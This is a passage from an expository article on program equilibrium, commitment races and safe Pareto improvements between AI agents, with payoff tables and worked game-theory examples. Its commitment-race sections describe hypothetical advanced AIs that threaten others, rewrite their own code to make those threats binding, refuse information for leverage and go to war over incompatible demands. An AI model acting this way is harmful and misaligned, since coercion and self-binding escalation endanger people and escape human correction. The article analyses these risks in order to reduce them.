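Two DupocBots are in equilibrium because no program can exploit DupocBot, so neither designer can get 3 by switching to another program. Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot also cooperates with versions of itself that are written differently, even in other programming languages.

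### What the programs search for matters

The same argument can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues' CUPOD, or CupodBot, cooperates *unless* it proves that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other when *k* is large, even though their rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's. Their prediction of defection is self-fulfilling, since each defects once it proves that the other will. When *k* is small, the search can miss even an easy proof. A CupodBot limited to ten characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof is longer than ten characters. So giving two CupodBots more time to analyse each other can end their cooperation.

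Another program from Critch and colleagues, CIMCIC, comes closer to Stackelberg reasoning. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will cooperate", and for large *k* it cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot. The apparently similar DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". Critch and colleagues expected DIMCID to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large *k* it defects against every program.

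This happens because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If DIMCID defects, "I cooperate" is false, so the statement it tries to prove is true whatever the other program does. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. DIMCID's designer wanted it to anticipate the other program's reply, but that reply doesn't affect what it does. An agent that works out replies by logical proof needs a better way to reason about actions it won't take.

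DupocBot has a different flaw. It cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues don't think decency requires this, though some readers may. They give the example of a person with a cold deciding whether to stay at home. The virus could have mutated into something worse and didn't, so on paper it "cooperated", but nobody thinks the person is obliged to let it infect their friends in return.

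Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and also that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against unconditional cooperators. The second proof often requires showing that some other program's search will fail, and Barasz and colleagues use a stronger proof system for that. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with limited proof length and only one proof system. Whether it cooperates with a copy of itself depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that a search of a given length finds nothing.

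How much of this applies to real AI systems is uncertain. Critch and colleagues argue that the reasoning doesn't need certainty. If two programs each look for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least 0.9, and then cooperate with probability 0.9, both cooperate at least 80% of the time. They also think the results could apply to any agent that derives beliefs from other beliefs and can reason about those derivations and the resources they require. But the programs still have to prove something about each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this may be impossible if the other program is a large neural network. DupocBot would then defect even if the network was going to cooperate.

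The time needed to search through every possible proof also grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that two DupocBots could finish almost immediately if the first proof they tried was the one given above. This would work for designers who expect that opponent, but it brings back some of CliqueBot's dependence on prior agreement.

### Cooperating after a simulation

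*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program, εGroundedFairBot, that does not use proofs. It cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program against its own code and copies that program's action.

If ε = 0.1 and two of these programs meet, the first cooperates immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates the second, which in turn either cooperates immediately or simulates the first. On average there are nine nested simulations, and the chance of more than 50 is about 0.5%. The chain is certain to end, and it ends only when a program cooperates without simulating the other. Every program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate every time.

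Suppose one designer switches to a program that cooperates with probability *p*. The remaining εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9*p*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so the designer who switched gets 3(0.1 + 0.9*p*) − *p*, or 0.3 + 1.7*p*. This is highest at *p* = 1, where it equals 2, so the designer gains nothing by switching. The same conclusion holds for any ε up to two-thirds.

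With ε = 0.1, this simpler program loses 0.1 on average to a program that always defects, while DupocBot would lose nothing. But the other program can be as opaque as a neural network, as long as it can be run. It must also be unable to detect that it is in a simulation, because otherwise it could cooperate there and defect in the actual game.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Each level of simulation acts like an earlier round, although the players meet only once. Other strategies for repeated games can become programs in the same way.

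Programs whose designers solved the problem differently might still fail to cooperate with each other, as differently written CliqueBots do. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether such programs can cooperate. The Löb argument also works for DupocBot and εGroundedFairBot. If there is a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. εGroundedFairBot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot. The prediction is again self-fulfilling, so both programs cooperate for large enough *k*, even though their designers used different methods.

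### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

The 2019 program can fail with three or more players. If each program simulates two others with probability 0.9, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process may never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always work either, because a program that observes player 2 defecting can't determine whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

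Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by having each program first draw a random number that sets how many imaginary earlier rounds there are. The program then simulates everyone in those rounds, and controls the simulated programs' random numbers so that each starts at an earlier round, which limits how deep the simulations can go. The expected running time is still infinite if the program repeats computations, but becomes manageable if it stores each result and reuses it.

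If these programs have access to the same random numbers, they can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their choices, as long as each player gets strictly more than it could secure on its own. Without shared random numbers, they can't sustain some of these payoffs, as Cooper and colleagues show with an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces.

If all three pirates cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others nothing. But if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does, so the threat of two lawyers is enough to deter a pirate who always defects. Now suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability three-quarters, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one simulation. Each of the others independently sees it defect in three-quarters of simulations, so they both hire lawyers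 only nine-sixteenths of the time. The first pirate then averages 10.75, which is more than it gets by cooperating. If the other two respond by defecting instead, it still averages about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers no program based on simulation can match the full range of Tennenholtz's theorem. They also find that this limitation nearly disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is one of these games, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

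### DupocBot against CupodBot

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong by hand, as the mistake about DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore specified an exact proof system for the programs to use and formalized the whole theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months.

They also settled what DupocBot and CupodBot do when they meet, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program's code gives the other. Critch and colleagues suspected that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, but they couldn't rely on this symmetry because the proof system might treat the two actions differently.

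Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system in which swapping the two action symbols in any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. These proofs mirror each other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it would cooperate. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1, whatever the value of *k*. A program that cooperates by default can therefore lose to one that defects by default, even when each can read all of the other's code.

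### A population of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues then asked which programs designers would choose from a library of eight. Some of these programs decide by simulating how their opponent would treat a third program.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always |
| DefectBot | never |
| DupocBot | if it proves that the other cooperates with it |
| CupodBot | unless it proves that the other defects against it |
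| TitForTatBot | if the other cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | if the other defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | if the other cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | if the other defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |

The designers may also choose among programs at random. The resulting equilibria fall into three separate groups:

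| Group | Programs that designers may choose | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0% | 0 |

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least one-ninth. Cooperation needs DupocBot because it defects against DefectBot. In a mixture of CooperateBot and DupocBot, DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from DupocBot, so it averages more than the mutual cooperation payoff of 2 when CooperateBot makes up more than two-thirds of the mixture. TitForTatBot can partly replace DupocBot because it also defects against DefectBot, but OBot exploits TitForTatBot.

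To see which equilibrium a population might reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated *replicator dynamics*, in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all 1,000 cases, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived in 955.

Mutual defection is a fragile equilibrium here. If a few DupocBots enter a population of DefectBots, they get 0 against the DefectBots, as everyone does, and 2 against each other, so they earn more than average and spread.

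This depends on which other programs are present. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one named target, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. One of the new programs defects only against DupocBot, so it gives DefectBot a payoff of 3 and DupocBot nothing, which can cancel DupocBot's advantage while it is rare. The outcomes of two pairings in the original library also depend on the unsolved problem about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

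These results are good evidence that reading can favour cooperation, at least when programs can read each other's code in full. The same paper finds that cooperation disappears when they see too little of it. But the researchers chose the programs in the library and started each simulation with all eight present. Two designers whose programs will meet only once also have no such population to learn from.

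### Many outcomes remain possible

Critics of the second view can point out that reading adds good equilibria without removing the bad ones. If one designer submits DefectBot, the other can do no better than to submit it too. In Chicken, programs can sustain mutual swerving, which gives 3 each, by going straight against anyone who breaks the pattern. But the two equilibria in which one driver yields remain. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem but provide no way to solve it.

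No program does best against every opponent, because for any program there could be another that cooperates with everyone except that one. Barasz and colleagues think such programs are unlikely to arise naturally, but they haven't found a satisfactory definition of the best program, even among those that decide by proof.

Critch and colleagues offer a partial defence. Two players can reach a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game only if each already has some reason to expect the other to play its part, perhaps because they have talked or a mediator has advised them. If they can come to understand each other that well, they could use the same understanding to reveal conditional commitments and reach a better outcome. The problem of selection is therefore still unsolved, but it is no worse than in ordinary game theory.

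Another possible solution is to apply Stackelberg reasoning to each designer's choice of program. Suppose first that programs can't randomise. The other designer can always secure 0 by submitting DefectBot, so no program can get them to accept −1. A designer can then get at most 2, which DupocBot achieves. If both designers reason this way and choose DupocBot, their programs will cooperate. But CliqueBot also achieves 2 against its best reply, and CliqueBot and DupocBot defect against each other. The designers therefore still need a reason to prefer programs that cooperate with a wide range of others.

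If programs can randomise, the same reasoning can leave both designers with 0. A designer could submit a program that cooperates half the time with any program that provably always cooperates with it, and defects against all others. The other designer's best reply is to submit a program that always cooperates with it, which earns 0.5 instead of 0. The first designer then gets 2.5, more than the 2 from submitting DupocBot. But if both designers submit the randomising program, neither program always cooperates, so both defect and each designer gets 0. As in Chicken, each designer does best by making a demand that the other accepts, but both lose if neither gives way.

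## The view that being readable leads to races to commit

Two designers who both submit programs that demand the larger share are in the same position as two drivers in Chicken. A driver who expects the other to predict their move goes straight, hoping to get 4 instead of 1. If both do this, they crash and get 0.

This can happen even if neither driver is confident that the other will see its choice in advance. Suppose a driver thinks there is a probability *q* that the other will see its choice and make the best reply, and that otherwise the other has already committed to going straight. Going straight is worth 4*q* and swerving is worth 1 either way, so going straight is better if *q* is above 25%. Two drivers who both put *q* at 30% will go straight, although each thinks a crash is 70% likely.

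In the Battle of the Sexes, another standard game, two players want to do the same thing but disagree about which thing. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe a version in which two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting for the people they work for:

| | Assistant 2 picks slot 1 | Assistant 2 picks slot 2 | Assistant 2 picks slot 3 |
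|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant 1 picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant 1 picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without slot 3, this is the Battle of the Sexes. If assistant 1 expects assistant 2 to foresee its choice, slot 1 earns it 3 and slot 2 earns it 1, so it picks slot 1. Assistant 2 picks slot 2 for the same reason, and they don't meet. If both give way, assistant 1 picks slot 2 and assistant 2 picks slot 1, so they still don't meet, whereas two drivers in Chicken who both give way get 3 each.

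Stackelberg reasoning leads each player to aim for the payoff it would get as leader. Both can succeed only if a single outcome gives each its leader payoff, as hunting stag together does. Chicken has no outcome that gives both drivers 4, and the scheduling game has none that gives both assistants 3, so neither game is soluble.

### Why agents might race to commit

If leading is better than following, an agent may want to commit before the other one does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could lead advanced AIs into disaster. The argument is about "consequentialists", Kokotajlo's term for agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. Kokotajlo describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, but also give in to credible threats themselves,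 even threats made only to exploit them.

Concern for reputation usually limits how much an agent can control others by committing first. Even a consequentialist child would refuse to hand over their lunch money if doing so would invite more bullying. But if the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, the first agent to commit can largely control what later ones do.

"First" here is relative to each agent's own timeline of learning about the others, not to clock time. A consequentialist gives in to whatever commitments it has learned about so far. A driver who throws out the steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver does the same before noticing. Learning about another agent can therefore weaken an agent's bargaining position. A driver who looks and sees that the other has committed will swerve and get 1, while a driver who commits without looking can get 4 if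 the other one looks.

Thinking about another agent carries the same risk as observing it, because working out what it would do is in effect learning about it. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to let a shared pot grow or to end the game and take the larger share. Both benefit from letting the pot grow, but each does better by stopping just before the other would. Similarly, agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing early, when it knows less.

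Hasty commitments can lead agents to carry out threats that nobody wanted carried out. One agent may commit to attacking unless another pays, while the other has already committed never to pay. Agents can also commit to incompatible demands. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that both resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, and the other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* as its threshold. When they meet years later, they go to war.

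Both solutions are standard definitions of a reasonable deal, but they can divide a resource very differently. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each AI 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could hope for, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. If each AI has adopted the definition that favours it, the first will demand about 67 and the second 50, and each will regard the other as a bully.

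People seldom carry out devastating threats, but Kokotajlo thinks AIs might do so more often. An AI could bind itself by altering its own code, which would also make its threats more credible. Some AIs might be hard to retaliate against, or might not expect to deal with anyone who would remember their past behavior. As an example, he describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly that would have gone if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

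Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big. Committing early helps only against agents that will notice and give in, so an agent that expects to meet many stubborn ones has less reason to race. But an agent that will never give in has also committed early, and two such agents can still disagree about what counts as a threat.

### Why reading doesn't settle who leads

If only one driver can read the other's plan, the driver whose plan can be read leads. If both can read each other's plans, each wants the other to read first. In the usual model of program equilibrium, both designers submit their programs at the same time, so neither designer can respond to the other's choice, though the programs can respond to each other.

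DiGiovanni and colleagues show how the scheduling assistants can fail to meet in this setting. Assistant 2's designer could submit a flexible program that picks slot 1 if the other program is "always slot 1" and otherwise picks slot 2. This avoids a clash with an opponent that can't change its choice. But if assistant 1's designer expects the flexible program, the best reply is "always slot 1", which earns 3.

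Suppose assistant 1's designer thinks there is a probability *r* that assistant 2 will use the flexible program, and that otherwise it will use "always slot 2". "Always slot 1" then has an expected payoff of 3*r*. Any other program gets at most 1, because assistant 2 will pick slot 2 whether its program is flexible or rigid. The rigid program is therefore better if *r* is above one-third. If both designers reason like this, both submit rigid programs and the assistants don't meet. Programs can be flexible only because they can read each other, and here each designer chooses a rigid program because they expect the other's may be flexible.

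Agents don't need to commit at exactly the same moment for this to happen. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. They could instead promise to lower their demands if they discover a clash. But the Center on Long-Term Risk, the London research group behind the agenda, points out that an AI that will back down invites others to demand more, so each may keep its commitment unconditional.

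Agents may even refuse information. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of Alice, an AI that wants to adopt a sophisticated bargaining program but can't yet commit to it credibly. Another AI, Bob, might meanwhile commit to a high demand, but only if he expects Alice to learn of it and adapt. She might therefore shut off the channel through which she would find out, and let him see that she has done so. The risk is that Bob does the same. When agents can choose what to read and when, they compete over the order of moves.

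### Choosing a policy in advance

One response is that a better reasoner wouldn't give in to threats. An *updateless* agent uses its initial beliefs to choose a policy for everything it might later learn, and it follows that policy even when another action looks better. If its policy is never to give in to threats, learning about a threat doesn't weaken its position, and anyone who knows its policy has nothing to gain by threatening it.

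Threatening an agent that never gives in is pointless, but the other agent may not know that it faces one. One reply in the online discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda is that the other agent might have expected a different policy when it made its commitment. By the time it discovers its mistake, it can no longer withdraw the threat.

An updateless agent's policy also depends on its *priors*, the beliefs it starts with. A driver whose prior for *q* is 30% could adopt a policy of going straight whatever it learns, and two drivers with that policy will crash. A policy of swerving whenever the other driver has already committed would prevent the crash, but it would also reward the other driver for committing. An agent has to use its priors to decide how much its actions should depend on what it learns, and agents with different priors may choose incompatible policies.

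An updateless agent responds to news only in ways it has already approved, so it has one less reason to avoid learning. But it still has to choose a policy, and it has a reason to do so before others choose theirs. Kokotajlo says becoming updateless is similar to making many commitments at once, and expects consequentialists to have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible.

### Would superintelligent agents find this easy?

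An essay from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that agents don't need to hurry. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) According to the essay, an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before reading the other's commitment and doesn't use so much computing power that the other can no longer predict it. Both agents would then choose their demands carefully, without seeing each other's, and since both are very intelligent, the demands would nearly match.

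The essay also proposes graded punishments, so that a small mismatch does little damage. Suppose two agents dividing a pie have each committed to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each agent's loss makes it punish the other further, but the process settles at 47% each.

The agents' losses grow quickly with the size of the mismatch. If both agents demand *d*% and use the same rule, each ends up with (200 − 3*d*)%. Two demands of 60%, as in DiGiovanni's example, would leave each agent with 20% of the pie, and two demands of two-thirds would leave them with nothing. The proposal therefore depends on the agents guessing each other's demands closely. Greater intelligence might help them do this, but it would also help each of them find ways to claim a little more.

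Four days after posting the essay, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy, promising to yield to opponents that made themselves immovable *before* they could have known about the exception. This seems harmless to the agent, because the exception can't have encouraged those opponents. But if agents generally reason this way, they gain by making themselves immovable early, and the race to commit returns. The author still thought that graded punishments could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the title.

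### Delaying when commitments take effect

Agents could also agree to a waiting period. Under one proposal, they publish their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain (a public record that many computers maintain together), and each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed time. Until then, the agent can withdraw it.

Suppose the period is one minute and driver 1 commits to going straight. Driver 2 makes the same commitment a second later, before seeing driver 1's. The rules let only the later driver's final decision depend on the earlier driver's, so driver 2 can decide to withdraw if driver 1 doesn't. Driver 1 keeps its commitment and driver 2 withdraws. Driver 1 gets 4 and driver 2 gets 1, instead of crashing.

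To stop the drivers from racing to announce that they won't withdraw, the system requires each to submit a sealed final decision and reveal it only after the waiting period. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so a driver can't safely leak its decision to put pressure on the other.

The delay also gives the drivers time to find a better deal. If both swerve and driver 2 pays driver 1 an amount worth 1.5, driver 1 gets 4.5 and driver 2 gets 1.5, which both prefer to 4 and 1. A further rule in the proposal makes this possible by letting driver 1 make its withdrawal depend on driver 2's promise to pay.

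Agents still race to publish first, but the race produces a clear order of moves. However, agents may also be able to commit outside the system, for example by rewriting their own code. The system works only if these outside commitments are harder to make or less credible, and an agent that is good at making them has little reason to join. Driver 2 could also refuse to back down in the hope that driver 1 will.

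### Making clashes less costly

Other researchers accept that agents may clash and try to limit the damage. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Players may fail to agree on one because they disagree about what would happen without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of two drivers in Chicken who could toss a coin to decide who swerves. If each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will agree to the coin toss. A *safe* Pareto improvement avoids this problem because it is better for the players whatever they would otherwise have done.

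According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version of this idea in unpublished work in 2016. Suppose an AI would give in to threats against its data centre. Its designers could make it care slightly more about some worthless object, called a *surrogate goal*, than about the data centre, and give in just as readily to threats against that object. An extortionist would then threaten the object instead, and if the AI refused to pay, nothing of value would be lost.

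Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a numerical example based on Chicken. Player 2 has an extra option, to concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, whatever player 1 does. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so it would never choose to concede. But the total of 8 is more than any other outcome offers, and the players can use it to replace the game with a better one:

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
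|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 goes straight, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the new game, each player writes "straight" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both have committed beforehand to act on the results as follows. If player 1 writes "straight" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3, so they get 5 and 3. If both write "swerve", player 2 concedes and receives 4. If both write "straight", they actually crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each.

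Every new payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players' incentives haven't changed. In both games, a driver should go straight only if it is more than five-sixths sure that the other will swerve. If the players had raised only the crash payoff in the original game, say to 0 each, a driver would have needed to be only more than one-third sure, and might have gone straight more often. Two drivers who both insist on leading still do badly in the new game, but they lose 2 each instead of 9.

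Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, state the two assumptions behind this argument. The first is that removing an option that is always worse than another doesn't change how players play. The second is that players will play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Both assumptions are plausible, and neither requires predicting who will swerve.

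The example also depends on a useful option that nobody would normally choose, and on players who can make binding payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments make safe improvements available in many more randomly generated games. If the players can also make contracts with an outside party, such as an insurer, safe improvements exist in almost every game except those where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

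### Would each agent agree to it?

To study whether agents would adopt an improvement that benefits everyone, DiGiovanni and colleagues use *renegotiation programs*. Each contains an ordinary program as its default, checks whether the other program also renegotiates, and works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. The scheduling assistants could both propose slot 3 whenever their defaults pick different slots, which would give each a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

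An agent might worry that willingness to renegotiate will make others bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming players are certain that others will treat a renegotiation program exactly as they would treat its default, unless both sides agree on an improvement. Under this assumption, a player can't end up worse off by being willing to renegotiate.

Players may still want different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. A fixed rule then selects an outcome from the overlap. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, they prove that players have no reason to reject programs that guarantee each of them the least it could get in any *efficient* outcome, meaning one that allows no further Pareto improvement. In the scheduling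 game, this minimum is 1 each, which is what an assistant would get by giving in completely.

However, the guarantee could encourage the behaviour it protects against. If an assistant gets 1 from a clash and 1 from giving in, it loses nothing by always insisting on its favourite slot. Two assistants that do this get 1 each, when they could have averaged 2 by tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2. The new version of Chicken avoids this by raising the payoffs for giving in along with the payoff for a crash.

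DiGiovanni treats this as an open problem. Other agents may take part only if their participation doesn't lead an agent to demand more, and it isn't clear how to define that condition. An AI might demand 60% whether or not the other takes part, but might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other would refuse. The AI passes a test that compares its demands with and without the other's participation, but fails one that compares its actual demand with what it would have demanded if it had known about the refusal.

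The 2024 proof also assumes that agents commit independently and that each can verify how the other would have responded to different programs. DiGiovanni thinks the first assumption may not be essential, but hasn't settled this. The agenda calls for changes to the 2024 algorithm because the algorithm offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists another obstacle: refusing an improvement might signal aggressiveness, which an agent could see as an advantage.

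An early commitment can also rule out a safe improvement later. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Safe improvements don't require agents to agree on who leads or what is fair, but agents must be able to adopt them before a clash occurs.

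### Conflicts over private information

In all these examples, the agents know each other's payoffs. Conflict can also start because one agent has information that it can't safely reveal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries that want the same territory. Country 1 proposes a way to divide it, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong.

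For example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war costs each side 0.1. A weak army would win with probability 20% and a strong one with probability 60%, so country 2 will accept 0.1 if its army is weak but insist on 0.5 if it is strong. If country 1 offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 for certain. If it offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 against a weak army but has to fight a strong one, which is worth 0.3 to it. It therefore makes the low offer if it thinks the chance of a strong army is below two-thirds, and this leads to war if the army is in fact strong.

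Country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors see its army. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is the weak point in its defences. Country 1 won't attack without knowing which one it is, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, it would know where to strike. Country 2 may therefore keep the inspectors out and fight, even though it could have proved its strength.

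Conditional disclosure removes this obstacle. Country 2 commits to admitting inspectors only if country 1 has committed to leaving the weak point alone and to offering, say, 0.55 to a strong army. Country 1 then gets 0.45 instead of 0.3, and country 2 gets 0.55 instead of 0.5.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments like these can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each player, whatever its private information, at least the payoff it could expect if the others punished it. The punishers share their information with each other but keep it from the player they are punishing. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that does this by extending εGroundedFairBot to cover disclosure as well as cooperation. If ε is 1%, a player who switches to another program gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

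The theorem assumes that commitments are binding and that nobody can fake a disclosure. Language models sometimes break their announced plans, so those plans wouldn't meet the first condition. Players must also start with the same beliefs about what private information others might have, and trust a shared source of random numbers. An agent that shows its code may also give away private information stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information separate from the code, or placing copies of the agents in a sealed box where they can read each other's code. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. In 2023 they thought that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough, or able to make strong enough commitments, for any of this to work in practice.

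Conditional disclosure also does not settle how to divide the gains from avoiding a war. When country 2 is strong, both countries prefer peace if it receives between 0.5 and 0.7. But if country 2 commits to admitting inspectors only in return for 0.65, and country 1 commits to offering no more than 0.55, the inspectors stay out and the countries fight.

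## How much must agents see of one another?

In most of the models so far, an agent sees another's commitment or program either perfectly or not at all. Real observation usually falls between the two. An agent may misread what another has done, know only which company built the other agent, or have test results that cover only a few situations. How much this matters depends on what kind of information is missing or wrong, as well as how much.

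### When the follower may misread the leader

In Bagwell's leader-and-follower game, the leader gets 5 by playing S if the follower sees the move, and 4 if both choose at the same time. Suppose instead that the follower receives a signal of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time and, for now, that neither player randomises.

In an equilibrium, the follower's strategy must be a best reply to what the leader actually does. If the leader is certain to play S, a signal of C can only be an error, so the follower should play S whatever the signal. But then the leader's move no longer affects the reply, and the leader would rather play C and collect 6, so this is not an equilibrium. If the leader is certain to play C, the follower ignores the signal and plays C, and the leader has no reason to change, since S would earn it only 3. The only equilibrium in which the leader's move is certain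 is therefore (C, C), as in simultaneous play. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the leader's advantage.

The signal is still 99% accurate, and the follower would lose very little by trusting it. But a follower who already knows what the leader will do has no use for evidence about it. The follower benefits from this, getting a payoff of 4 instead of 2.

Noise does less harm in a Stackelberg-soluble game such as the stag hunt. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium when the hunters choose simultaneously, so it remains one when the follower observes the leader's choice with noise. Perfect observation would rule out hunting hare together, but noisy observation does not, because a follower who is sure that the leader chose hare will dismiss a signal of "stag" as a mistake.

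Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) objected in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. His game always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

Suppose the signal is wrong 10% of the time and the leader plays S with probability 0.9. A signal of C then has two equally likely explanations. Either the leader played S and the signal is wrong (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), or the leader played C and the signal is right (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). The follower is therefore indifferent between its two replies to that signal, and in this equilibrium it plays S with probability 0.375. It always answers a signal of S with S. The leader's expected payoffs are:

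- From S: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (0.375 × 5 + 0.625 × 3) = 4.875.
- From C: 0.9 × (0.375 × 6 + 0.625 × 4) + 0.1 × 6 = 4.875.

The leader is indifferent too, so neither player gains by changing its strategy, and the leader keeps nearly all of its advantage. The leader occasionally plays C, which gives the follower a reason to pay attention to the signal.

In a second mixed equilibrium, close to simultaneous play, the leader gets 4.125. So with noise, the leader's advantage is still possible, but it is only one of several outcomes. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory for choosing among equilibria that selects the one favouring the leader. But too much noise eliminates the advantage. If the follower simply trusts a signal with error rate *e*, S earns the leader 5 − 2*e* and C earns it 4 + 2*e*. Above an error rate of 25%, C is better even against this trusting follower, and (C, C) is the only remaining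 equilibrium.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the analysis to more than two players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. They showed that if the noise is small and the payoffs contain no coincidences such as exact ties, at least one outcome that backward induction allows without noise remains approximately available.

### Missing signals and the cost of looking

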